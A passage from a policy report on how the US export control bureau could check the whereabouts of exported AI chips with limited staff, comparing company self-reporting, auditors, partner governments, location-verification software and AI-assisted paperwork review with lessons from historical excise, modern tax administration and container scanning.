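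The table applies the rule to one task, confirming that a data centre still has its chips. The inputs are invented, but their order roughly follows the evidence discussed below. In each case, the agency rechecks a tenth of the reports, and an inspection by its own staff would take 10 person-days.

| Delegate | Handling cost (k) | False reports (f) | Total cost in person-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
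| The operator or the chip seller | 0.5 | 10 percent | 19.5 |
| An auditor whom the operator chooses | 1 | 6 percent | 12.8 |
| A partner government | 2 | 3 percent | 8.4 |
| Location software | 3, including false alarms | 2 percent | 7.6 |
| An auditor whom the agency assigns | 1 | 2 percent | 5.6 |

### Chip sellers and cloud companies

Handing tasks to companies costs least because they already have the orders, contracts and delivery addresses. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that other industries do similar work for governments, such as airlines checking passenger lists and banks checking their customers' identities. The board describes a system in which a developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm that it had done so before providing the compute. But the board says self-reporting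 can't replace outside oversight.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, show why BIS can't rely entirely on a seller's own chip count. Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days and became its largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. In November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, citing a significant risk that it was involved in diverting chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips in Megaspeed's deployments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's count may be correct. But Nvidia earned money from these sales and would be embarrassed if chips were missing, so BIS would need to repeat at least part of the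 count.

Companies can also withhold what they know. Bloomberg found a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips listed as loan collateral at a data centre in Shanghai, where it is illegal to send them without a US licence. Reporters entered the serial number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte declined to tell them who had bought it, so finding the buyer needed legal powers.

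Nvidia has become stricter with its customers under pressure from Congress. It has reportedly removed half of the Asian companies on its list of pre-approved buyers and told cloud providers to keep at least 51 percent of their computing services for customers outside China. It also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery and appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to CEO Jensen Huang, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia hasn't disclosed what happens to a customer who fails an inspection.

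BIS has traditionally let companies design their own compliance programmes, meaning the staff, training and written procedures they use to follow the rules. Senate investigators concluded that this preference for voluntary cooperation had led to inadequate controls in the semiconductor industry, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Senate Committee Releases Report Assessing Commerce's Enforcement*. The investigators criticised BIS for not requiring chip companies to include specific elements in their programmes. Standard programmes would also be cheaper to supervise, because an official could compare one company's records with another's.

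Employees can provide a check on their own company. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. BIS would have to start a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If 200 credible reports arrived each year and each took the average 38 agent-days, they would occupy about 35 agents, more than a tenth of all positions in BIS enforcement.

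### More duties for companies, less guidance from BIS

The previous leaders of BIS were "asking the private sector to step up more than it has", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement, Compliance, Regulatory Efforts Reflect Expanded Role for BIS*. They offered help in return, such as guidance for the freight forwarders who arrange shipments. According to Kharon, Matthew Axelrod, who ran enforcement at the time, has said that forwarders and banks must help stop diversion, but that the government must also explain the rules to industry.

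Since then the duties have grown, most recently with the November 2026 rule on remote access, while government help appears to have shrunk. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, wrote that many of BIS's activities had paused or slowed after years of extensive outreach and guidance. In September, CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reported that penalties were rising while government training slowed. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, made the same complaint in November and proposed ways to keep the burden on companies manageable. Timura and Toussaint's article appeared on the website of Gibson Dunn, a law firm that advises exporters, but CSIS has less commercial interest in the issue.

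Small companies probably suffer most. A speaker quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Smaller Firms Still Surprisingly Naive About Export Compliance Obligations, Panel Says* (2025) called small and medium-sized firms "much more ill-equipped to understand due diligence" than larger ones. In October 2026, Lambda Research, which makes optical design software, agreed to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations. BIS increased the penalty partly because the company had no written procedures or trained staff, according to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026).

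Kessler defends the emphasis on penalties. He told Congress that too many businesses had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business", according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). Higher penalties should deter companies that break the rules on purpose, but they do less to prevent violations by a company that doesn't know it must check who owns its customer.

Guidance reduces f, the rule's rate of false reports, by preventing honest mistakes. Suppose one BIS adviser works full time with a group of resellers and reduces the rate from 6 to 4 percent. With the earlier numbers, each report then takes 3.6 fewer person-days, so the post saves more time than the adviser's 220 working days if the group submits more than about 60 reports a year. Cutting such a post to hire another investigator could therefore be a mistake.

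A 2024 CSIS report proposed a more formal arrangement, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). BIS would approve trusted sellers and logistics companies in advance, and some of them would have to earn a compliance certificate, use digital waybills and report suspicious shipments every month. If 500 companies took part and each report took an hour to read, BIS would need between three and four people just to read them. A later section covers customs services' experience with trusted traders.

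### Private auditors

Under Grunewald's proposal, auditors would make about 840 inspections a year for every million chips, and 6 to 14 people at BIS would supervise them. If each inspection takes 12 person-days, BIS would need about 100 field inspectors to do the work itself. If it instead repeated only a tenth of the audits, it would need about 10 inspectors in addition to the supervisors, for a total of 16 to 24 people.

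Using auditors helps an agency most when the work is long and routine. The saving nearly disappears if the inspections are quick. Grunewald expects them to cost about $3,000 each, which might pay for two person-days. BIS would then need only 17 inspectors to do the work itself, while using auditors would still require 8 to 16 people to supervise them and repeat a tenth of their visits.

The importers would pay the auditors, so BIS would have to keep importers from rewarding lenient ones. It could copy Gujarat by choosing the auditor for each site at random and collecting the fees in a central fund. This requires a large enough pool of auditors, and BIS would have to exclude any who also sell consulting services to the data centre. Auditors have no legal right to enter a building abroad, so BIS would have to make access a condition of the export licence.

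### Partner governments

On its own territory, a foreign government can search an office, demand a reseller's bank records and arrest the owner, while neither BIS nor an auditor can do so there. Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Singapore has also been investigating Megaspeed.

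Foreign customs services also have data that BIS lacks. Matthew Borman, a former BIS official, said the bureau would benefit from more information about sensitive goods leaving third countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025). BIS can see a server go from the United States to Malaysia, but any onward shipment may appear only in Malaysian records. Licence records don't reliably show where goods are either, because exporters use only about half of the licences BIS approves.

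The United States has shared work like this before. BIS, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom drew up a joint list of 38 items that Russia wanted for its weapons, and later extended it to 50, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. The list let all four watch for the same goods.

A partner government's interests may differ from those of the United States. A government that wants foreign companies to build data centres may be reluctant to embarrass them. BIS also can't easily check a partner's work itself, since its export control officers usually arrange their visits through the host government. It could instead compare the partner's reports with shipping data and serial numbers from other sources, and give more weight to reports from partners that have brought cases against their own companies.

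### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for AI chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). It is not yet law, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

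The original text before the U.S. Congress gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a more flexible version from June 2026 (Huizenga, 2026), would give Commerce a year to write the rule and let it accept periodic on-site audits, attestations from a reliable company that still controls the chips, or location checks over the network. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The bill doesn't direct Commerce to require hardware changes or a switch that disables smuggled chips. Eastland reports that the bills changed only minimally on their way into the defence package.

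The network check times a chip's signed reply to a message from a landmark, a trusted server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 3,800 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, unless they extract the chip's signing key and answer from a computer in Malaysia.

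Timing is a more reliable way to locate a chip than looking up its internet address. The security company Lava found 32 B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China, but cautioned that the traffic could have passed through China while the hardware was elsewhere.

Nvidia already has software for this, called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs an open-source program that reads data from the chips and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that on Blackwell and newer chips, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the software mandatory for "neoclouds" (specialised companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Operators could then use it to show BIS inspectors where their chips are.

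The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small share given that Nvidia shipped the equivalent of almost 3 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement takes effect. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't tell inspectors who is using it.

The most useful part of the June bill for BIS may be the register it allows. BIS could record each exported chip's location and current user, and require anyone in the supply chain to supply that information. Gigabyte could then no longer refuse to name its customer to BIS.

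### Would false alarms overwhelm the investigators?

Gregory Dunlap, who ran BIS's Los Angeles field office until 2025, told Export Compliance Daily that chip tracking would produce many "false positives", and that BIS's already overloaded agents would have to investigate each one a company reported. He would rather spend the money on end-use checks and better paperwork. Dunlap now works for a law firm that advises exporters, but his objection deserves an answer, because a chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off or behind a new firewall.

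Suppose BIS tracks a million chips abroad, and each month 0.1 percent of them fail to reply for no obvious reason. That makes 12,000 alarms a year. If an analyst can resolve nine in ten in half a day each, and the rest take an agent five days, the alarms would occupy about 52 people. At a failure rate of 1 percent, they would occupy 520, far more than the 299 positions that BIS enforcement has now. At 0.01 percent, five people would be enough. (These figures are invented.)

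So Dunlap is right if BIS treats every silent chip as a possible crime, but BIS doesn't have to. The June text would give companies reasonable time to repair the tracking before they report a failure. Because smugglers tend to take whole servers or racks, BIS could also set a minimum size for inquiries, such as 64 chips at one site that have been silent for a month. This would miss a thief who takes one server at a time, so random inspections would have to cover that risk.

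The June bill also lets Commerce accept attestations instead of location data from companies with US headquarters, provided they keep secure control of the chips. The big American cloud companies own most of the world's AI chips, so this would spare BIS a lot of alarms. But it would also bring back the weakness of self-reporting, so BIS would need to inspect some of those companies' sites too.

Mechanisms built into chips could eventually verify more than location. The UN board notes that they wouldn't be limited by how many sites an auditor can handle, which makes them attractive as computing grows. But the experts it cites disagree on whether such mechanisms could work between rival states. The most optimistic expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

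### AI for targeting and paperwork

Software could help with targeting, which BIS specialists still do largely by hand. BIS told the inspector general that work on automated tools was under way "pending available funding", and refused to study the cost separately. BIS's case management system can't import a suspicious transaction from the export databases, so specialists type in the details themselves. The Senate investigators found that the agency's computer systems had hardly changed since 2006.

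AI models in late 2026 can compare an invoice, a waybill and a licence and list the discrepancies much faster than a person can. The number of warnings staff can follow up then becomes the limit. If a model flagged 1 percent of the 1.79 million yearly exports to China and Hong Kong, it would produce 17,900 warnings. Reading them at half an hour each would take about five people, which BIS could afford. But the bureau made 1,786 post-shipment visits worldwide in fiscal 2025, so at that rate it could inspect at most a tenth of the flagged shipments, even if it made no other visits. The model would therefore have to rank the shipments well, and ranking is harder to test than spotting a wrong address.

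BIS could train such a model on its past end-use checks, but the model would miss the same cases the specialists miss, so officers would still have to make some visits at random.

Unlike a seller or a badly paid auditor, a model has no financial interest in a false report. But its mistakes are more uniform than those of a careless analyst, who misses only some of the shipments on one desk. A smuggler who finds a kind of invoice that the model always accepts can use it for every shipment. Forged papers that agree with each other would also get past the model, and prosecutors say the defendants in the Super Micro case falsified documents.

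Checking a model's work takes little staff time. In about six weeks, two analysts could reread 3,000 randomly chosen records that the model had cleared, at ten minutes per record. If they found no mistakes, BIS could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of the model's clearances were wrong. However, 0.1 percent of 1.79 million exports is almost 1,800 shipments, and the analysts would have seen only the same papers as the model.

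Some of the most useful automation doesn't need AI. A program could prevent the watch-list delays described earlier by adding the buyer's name to the list as soon as a supervisor closes an unverified check. It could also alert the supervisor if nobody has opened a required investigation. BIS has agreed to program its system so that supervisors confirm these follow-up steps.

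## What does the history of taxation show about inspection capacity?

Tax offices have centuries of experience inspecting reluctant businesses. At first they sent officers to measure goods in person. Later they made employers and banks report what people earned, and used auditors mainly for income that nobody else reported. An export control agency could try requiring sellers to report AI chip purchases in the same way, but a chip seller has different motives from an employer.

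### Measuring beer by hand

The British excise was a tax on goods such as beer, spirits, soap and candles. In the eighteenth century, its officers went to each brewery or distillery, measured the liquid in the vessels with a marked rod and worked out the duty. This work, called gauging, took some training. Officers entered the service by exam, according to the University of Warwick's *Alcohol and the Fiscal Military State*, and one of their manuals, *The Royal Gauger*, reached at least seven editions.

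Excise officers had to return often because a brewer could empty a vessel within days, and each new tax added more premises to visit. The excise service grew from 1,211 full-time employees in 1690 to 4,908 in 1783, according to John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989). By then Britain had more tax collectors, including customs officers, than Anglican clergymen.

Staff numbers later fell. Hansard (1910) records 3,211 supervisors, officers and assistants at the start of that year, though this may leave out some office staff. By then Parliament had abolished the taxes on soap, candles, glass and paper, so officers had fewer kinds of business to visit. The MP who asked for the figure still complained that staff were overworked.

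Excise officers in towns did their rounds on foot, and those in the countryside rode. Thomas Paine was an excise officer when he wrote *Case of the Excise Officers* (1772), a plea to Parliament for better pay. He counted eight mounted rounds for every five on foot. A mounted officer earned £50 a year, but taxes and other charges took about £4. Keeping a horse took at least £14, more than a quarter of the salary. BIS pays for its officers' travel, so the cost limits the number of checks rather than reducing officers' pay.

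### What it cost to keep the officers honest

The excise didn't trust its own officers much, so it made them write down each measurement, and a supervisor would later measure the same vessels again and compare the results. These were back-checks like those in the Gujarat experiment. The excise dismissed Paine in 1765 for recording inspections he hadn't made, but later rehired him.

In 1840 the Brentford excise district, west of London, had one supervisor for four foot rounds and two mounted rounds. If each round had one officer, that was one supervisor for six officers. The American aviation regulator had one employee for every 33 Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. The excise therefore had far more supervisors per inspector, even though its officers were public employees who did not work for the businesses they inspected.

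*Policing the Ports* (2018) describes how the excise also moved its officers between districts so that they wouldn't become too friendly with the traders they inspected. The officers bore much of the cost. Paine wrote that the rules sent them far from relatives who might have helped them, and that many mounted officers with families turned down better posts in towns because they couldn't afford to move. He once lent money to a colleague who would otherwise have had to leave his job. An inspectorate that rotates its staff today would have to pay for the moves, and new arrivals would need time to learn who owns which local companies.

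Paine's main argument was that low pay made officers easy to bribe. He knew of a fairly small trader who had cheated the government of more than £160 a year for several years, while the officer got a trifle in return. That sum would have paid three officers, or given 32 of them a raise of £5. He had also heard that many officers were "afraid to look into an unentered Room" (one the trader hadn't declared) in case they gave offence. Paine had an obvious interest in the matter, and Parliament didn't grant the raise. But the arithmetic is plausible, and an AI inspector who ignored one locked hall could similarly lose an agency far more than it saved on that inspector's salary.

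*Dissecting the Sinews of Power* (Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues, 2022) separated excise revenue by product and found that imported goods such as tea and tobacco contributed much more than historians had assumed. They had long treated the excise as a tax on British products. Imported tea and liquors accounted for nearly 40 percent of the excise revenue collected in London in 1741, so excise officers also kept track of foreign goods after they had left the port. BIS does much the same when it visits foreign buyers, except that the goods are by then in another country.

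The government could afford all this labour because officers brought in far more than they were paid. Paine put the duties they charged at nearly £5 million a year. Divided among the 4,908 employees of 1783, that is about £1,000 each, or 20 times an ordinary officer's salary. Chip inspectors collect no duty and, as an earlier section explained, fines are a poor basis for deciding how many inspectors to hire.

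### Fewer auditors and more reports

A modern income tax has too many taxpayers for inspectors to visit each one regularly. Americans file about 160 million individual returns a year. GAO reported in 2022 that the share audited by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had fallen from 0.9 percent of returns for 2010 to 0.25 percent for 2019. IRS officials blamed the decline mainly on a lack of staff.

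The most highly trained auditors at the IRS are its revenue agents, who handle complicated returns. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, counted 9,510 of them in 2017, a third fewer than in 2010 and the first total below 10,000 since 1953. Congress later gave the agency money to hire more, but the government cut the staff again in 2025. By March 2025 the IRS had lost about 3,600 revenue agents, or 31 percent, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. That implies a fall from about 11,700 to 8,100. By the middle of the year the whole agency had shrunk from about 102,000 employees to 76,000, which raised the number of individual returns per employee from about 1,600 to 2,100.

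The IRS estimates that even as audit rates fell, U.S. taxpayers paid most of their taxes voluntarily and on time, about 84 percent of what they owed for 2011 to 2013 and 85 percent for 2014 to 2016. Its projection for 2022 is also 85 percent, but that figure assumes that people still misreport at the rates found in the older audits, so it can't show whether the lack of auditors has begun to reduce compliance.

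Third-party reporting explains much of this. An employer tells the IRS what it paid each worker, a bank reports the interest on each account, and a computer compares these reports with the tax returns. The IRS has estimated how much income people misreport, depending on what it hears from others:

| Type of income | What the IRS hears from others | Share misreported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | The employer reports the full amount and withholds tax | 1 percent |
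| Interest, dividends, pensions | The payer reports the full amount | 6 percent |
| Capital gains, partnership income | Someone reports part of the information | 15 percent |
| Income from small businesses, farms and rents | Little or nothing | 55 percent |

These rates alone don't prove that the reports reduce cheating because, for instance, people who want to cheat might choose to run their own business. A Danish experiment gives better evidence.

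### The Danish experiment

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment run with Denmark's tax authority on a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. Random audits can show how much people in general cheat, which ordinary audits can't do because they concentrate on suspicious returns. The next year, the authority sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

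Third parties reported about 95 percent of all income in the sample. The auditors found that people had understated this income by only about 0.3 percent. For income that people reported themselves, the hidden amount equaled about 42 percent of what they had declared. Differences in honesty between people can't easily explain this gap, because the same people often had both kinds of income. Most Danes seem to report their wages correctly because they would be caught if they didn't.

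People who had been audited reported more income the following year, and so did those who received a threatening letter. But the increase came almost entirely from income without third-party reports. Auditors therefore still deter underreporting, as long as they examine income that nobody else reports.

The experiment also shows what it would take to do without third parties. The audits used about a fifth of the resources that Denmark spends on tax audits in a year. At that rate, auditing all of the country's roughly 4.5 million taxpayers would take almost 50 times the annual audit budget. (This is only an illustration, and it is probably too high because the sample included many people with complicated returns.)

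Requiring an identifying number can sometimes replace a large number of inspectors. Until 1987, Americans could claim a tax exemption for a child by writing down the child's name. When the government began to require a Social Security number for children aged five and over, the number of dependants on tax returns fell by about 7 million. Some were real children whom both divorced parents had been claiming, but others had probably never existed. A register of chips by serial number might reveal duplicates in the same way.

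But people who can't lie about one number may lie about another. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied Ecuadorian companies that had declared less revenue than their customers' reports showed. When the tax authority notified them of the difference, many companies corrected their revenue but also raised their declared costs, which no third party reported, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. Similarly, if sellers reported every AI chip sale but nobody checked scrapped chips, a smuggler could admit to buying 1,000 chips and falsely claim that 200 had broken.

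### What happened when Indonesia added staff

A reform in Indonesia suggests that the number of officials can matter a great deal, although third-party reporting might suggest otherwise. In 2007 the tax authority set up a special office in each of 13 regions for the region's largest companies. On average, about 330 companies moved to each office. The tax rules stayed the same and the staff had about as much experience as those elsewhere, but the new offices had many more staff per company.

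Basri, Felix and colleagues (2021) report in *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates* that the special offices had one account representative and one auditor for every 17 to 26 companies. The representative answers questions, sends letters about anything that looks odd, and visits the company if necessary. In ordinary offices, each representative and each auditor had 56 to 125 companies, plus hundreds or thousands of individual taxpayers.

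Companies that moved to the special offices paid 127 percent more tax than they otherwise would have. The extra administration cost about $800 per company per year and brought in about $52,000. The increase in tax paid was 64 percent in 2007 and roughly doubled by 2011, even though staffing hardly changed. This may be because officials were getting to know the companies. An agency that judges a new team after one year might therefore underestimate it.

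Much of the extra tax came from business that companies had previously kept off the books. Their reported sales rose by 75 percent and their reported costs by about as much, so their profit margins stayed the same. Uncovering this business is more like searching for undeclared chips than counting the chips on a list.

The tax authority had deliberately picked large companies, so the study wasn't a randomised experiment. Basri and colleagues compared them with companies that had similar tax payments and revenue in 2005, and the two groups had developed in much the same way until then. Chatib Basri was the finance minister in charge of the tax authority in 2013 and 2014, after the reform.

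A return this large is unusual. Basri and colleagues mention a 1998 Brazilian programme that gave towns cheap loans to improve their tax administration and brought in only about as much as it cost. Indonesian officials also had more unpaid tax left to find, because they were still comparing companies' value-added tax records by hand. BIS specialists also work mostly by hand, so the bureau may well resemble Indonesia in 2007 more than Denmark.

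In Gujarat, by contrast, the extra pollution inspections achieved little, probably because they went to randomly chosen plants. The Indonesian officials had a short list of companies and could decide which needed a letter, a meeting or a full audit. They were also trying to collect money that the companies still had, while a plant could go on polluting after the inspector left. If the officials' ability to choose explains the difference, BIS would gain more by giving each analyst a fixed group of companies than by setting a quota of visits.

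If BIS copied the Indonesian ratio of one analyst and one auditor for every 20 companies, it would need 50 people for 500 foreign data centres and another 200 to cover 2,000 distributors and resellers. These numbers are illustrative, and the ratio comes from tax offices whose staff did not have to travel abroad for visits.

Publishing a threshold can encourage companies to stay below it. Spain's largest companies deal with a special tax office, and Basri and colleagues cite research showing that suspiciously many companies stay just below the size that would move them there. Indonesia's tax authority didn't publish its formula, and companies there didn't cluster in this way. BIS has to publish the limit in its remote access rule so that operators know when they need a licence, but it could keep secret which operators below the limit it watches most closely.

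### Are chip sales like wages?

In some ways, chips are easier to track than income. There are few large sellers, so a few companies could report most sales, and much of the paperwork already exists. Each chip is also expensive, so reporting its serial number costs almost nothing relative to its price.

The incentives to report honestly are weaker for chip sales than for wages. An employer can deduct wages from its taxable profits, so it loses money if it reports less than it paid. A worker who wants to hide some wages therefore needs help from an employer who would rather report them in full. When a reseller supplies a smuggler, both profit from the sale and both want the government to believe that the chips are in Malaysia, so matching reports from the two are weak evidence of where the chips are.

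Large companies find it harder to keep this kind of agreement secret because any employee who knows about the evasion might tell the government, an idea Basri and colleagues take from earlier research. Many of Nvidia's thousands of employees could notice a false sales report, and whistleblower rewards would encourage them to speak up. A reseller with five employees who all share in the profits is much safer for a smuggler. This is a reason to require reports from the big companies and send inspectors mostly to the small ones.

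Resale also makes chips harder to track than wages. An employer's report of last year's wages doesn't go out of date, but a report that Nvidia sold a chip to a data centre in Singapore may be true in March and useless by June if the data centre has resold the chip. Every later owner would have to report too, and these owners are likely to be smaller and less well known than the original seller. Many of the chips without a known owner today may have disappeared from the records through resale.

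The table illustrates how much this could matter if exporters shipped a million chips and the share diverted in each channel equaled the share of income that Americans misreport. There is no particular reason why the rates should be the same.

| Channel | Chips | Share astray | Chips astray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large cloud companies buying directly | 700,000 | 1 percent | 7,000 |
| Known data centres buying through a distributor | 250,000 | 6 percent | 15,000 |
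| Small resellers whose customers nobody reports | 50,000 | 55 percent | 27,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 49,500 |

The small resellers handle 5 percent of the chips but account for more than half of those that go astray. If a tenth of the chips in the second group were also resold without a report and went astray as often as those in the third, the total would rise from 49,500 to about 61,800. Requiring people who resell chips to report it could therefore prevent thousands of losses, if they complied.

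BIS could also look for third parties who gain nothing from the sale, such as electricity companies, which already meter their customers. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that this metering makes electricity and water use easy to measure, but that it's much harder to tell how much of it is for AI. A power company could report that a building in Johor (in southern Malaysia) draws 10 megawatts, which would be a good reason to ask what is inside. But the company couldn't tell whether the chips are Nvidia's, and it would report to the Malaysian government, which would then have to share the data with BIS.

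Lenders know more, because cloud companies often borrow against their chips. A lender has a reason to keep a list of serial numbers, so it can check that the collateral exists and that the borrower hasn't pledged it twice. A list of loan collateral revealed the rack of Blackwell chips in Shanghai. But a lender in China may not care whether the chips are there legally, and a smuggler with enough cash doesn't need a loan.

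The gap between 1 percent for wages and 6 percent for interest is probably partly due to withholding, since the employer sends part of the tax to the government before the worker sees the money. The nearest equivalent for chips would be a refundable deposit. If buyers had to leave $3,000 per chip with the seller and got it back after three years of successful location checks, honest buyers would lose only the interest on that money. But the deposit would stop smuggling only if it were larger than the profit from selling the chip in China, and it would need to be much larger if smugglers expected to fool the checks.

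An employer who files false reports also risks prosecution by the government that receives them. A foreign reseller is harder to punish because its owner may start another company under a new name. Reports from such a company are useful mainly for deciding which address to inspect first.

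## What does the history of customs and trade control show?

Like tax officials, customs services mostly check documents, because they have too few people to inspect more than a small share of what crosses the border. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) planned to have 23,821 officers in fiscal 2017, according to NTEU's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection FY 2017 Budget Request*, testimony from the officers' union. That is about 80 times the number of positions in BIS enforcement. But by fiscal 2024, more than 88,500 containers and 1.15 million people were passing through US ports of entry on an average day, GAO reports. At the staffing level planned for 2017, that would be almost four containers and 48 people per officer each day, even if no officer took a day off.

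About 12 million shipping containers arrive in the United States by sea each year, according to CBO's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* (2016). CBP checks all of them for radiation but takes X-ray or gamma-ray images of only about 5 percent. Officers open a container if the image suggests something dangerous or doesn't match the shipping papers, so they open an even smaller share after imaging.

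Between 2020 and 2024, the share of land border traffic that CBP scans rose from 16 to 27 percent for commercial vehicles and from 2 to 8 percent for cars, according to Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026). But more scanners don't necessarily mean better inspections. GAO found that CBP tracks how often its large scanners are working but hasn't clearly defined or reported results for how much it inspects with them.

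### The law that required scanning everything

In 2007 Congress ordered that, by July 2012, every container bound for the United States go through both a radiation detector and an imaging machine at a foreign port before loading. Congress was worried that terrorists would hide a nuclear weapon in one. The law didn't specify who would do the scanning or pay for it.

CBP tried this at five ports, with the results below from GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2009).

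| Port | US-bound containers in fiscal 2008 | Share imaged during the trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Southampton, United Kingdom | 20,687 | 56 percent |
| Qasim, Pakistan | 29,191 | 86 percent |
| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | 188,438 | 78 percent |
| Busan, South Korea | 720,582 | 5 percent |
| Hong Kong | 894,080 | 3 percent |

The two big ports did so badly partly because Busan allowed scanning at only one of its eight terminals and Hong Kong at one of nine. Truck drivers there could also refuse to go through the imaging machine, which emits radiation. Containers that move from one ship to another were also a problem because they are hard to reach and may be on the dock only briefly. They make up about half of Hong Kong's US-bound containers and 87 percent of Singapore's. Singapore agreed to take part but withdrew before scanning began.

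Staffing was a problem even at Southampton, a small port, where British customs lent officers to the trial for six months and then withdrew them because the work kept them from domestic duties such as looking for drugs. CBP has no authority to search containers abroad, so it has to ask the host country's customs service. It has some leverage because it can forbid a ship to load a container bound for the United States. BIS has no equivalent power over a server that has left the country, though it can refuse the buyer's next licence.

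Remote review was probably the trial's most useful result for a small agency. CBP officers in Newark, Baltimore and Savannah could examine the images from Southampton and ask the team there to follow up. But people still had to look at the images. A CBP official told House members that no technology could yet find threats in them automatically, according to Defense Daily's *Technology Still Lacking To Automatically Find Threats In Shipping Containers*.

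The Congressional Budget Office estimated that scanning every US-bound container at foreign ports would cost $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years, compared with $1.3 billion for imaging 5 percent of them in the United States. Scanning at only the 121 busiest foreign ports, which load 97 percent of the containers, would save about $10 billion. Imaging every container after it reached a US port would cost only $4 billion to $8 billion more than current practice, but a bomb could go off in the port before anyone found it.

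The number of ports greatly affects how many staff are needed, as a rough calculation shows. A container takes three to five minutes to go through the equipment, so 12 million a year would take 350 to 590 people working 1,700 hours each. But these containers come from 453 ports, and staffing a single round-the-clock post at each would take about 2,300 people. Covering only the 121 busiest ports would take about 600. These figures are illustrative and leave out the people who move containers, study images and investigate alarms. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem with small data centres, where someone has to be available however little there is to inspect.

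Congress acknowledged in documents for a 2010 spending law that the 100% scanning goal wasn't yet feasible, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. The scanning law allows two-year extensions, and the Department of Homeland Security used one in 2012. It used another in 2014, when its secretary wrote that full compliance was "highly improbable, hugely expensive" even in the long term, according to The Loadstar's *US port capacity*. A third extension in 2016 moved the deadline to 2018.

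CBO couldn't say how much full scanning would reduce the risk, because a determined smuggler could also bring a weapon in by truck, private yacht or tunnel.

### Choosing containers from data

CBP asks for information before cargo arrives so that it does not have to examine every container. Under a programme called "10+2", importers supply ten pieces of information about each shipment and the shipping company supplies two. Software combines these with other records to help officers decide which containers are risky. Officers class about 5 percent of sea containers as high-risk, and CBP images those.

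Risk scoring reduces the number of container images from 12 million to about 600,000 a year. There seems to be little published evidence on how much it improves detection, because officers rarely examine the containers that the software rates as low-risk. Imaging a random sample of these containers would be an inexpensive way to find out. If one in 1,000 contained something illegal that showed up in an image, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. At CBP's current imaging cost of roughly $200 per container, the sample would cost about $600,000 a year.

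China's customs service has a computer randomly select some shipments for inspection under preset criteria, mainly to deter officers from colluding with traders, according to WCO News' *China’s latest initiatives to enhance Customs integrity and compliance*. An officer who doesn't control the selection can't promise, in return for a bribe, that a shipment will avoid inspection. Computer selection would be a cheap safeguard for BIS too, since its specialists choose the end-use checks themselves.

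Better selection also depends on what the agency does with the results. *Minimizing Smuggling and Restoring Public Trust in the Philippine Bureau of Customs* (Abante, 2019) recommends changes to how Philippine customs manages risk, but warns that they won't last without wider reform of the agency.

### Trusted traders

Customs services also reduce their workload by giving companies easier treatment in return for meeting security standards, as the United States does through the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT). The customs agency has to check that members meet the standards, but it can do this once every few years instead of inspecting each shipment.

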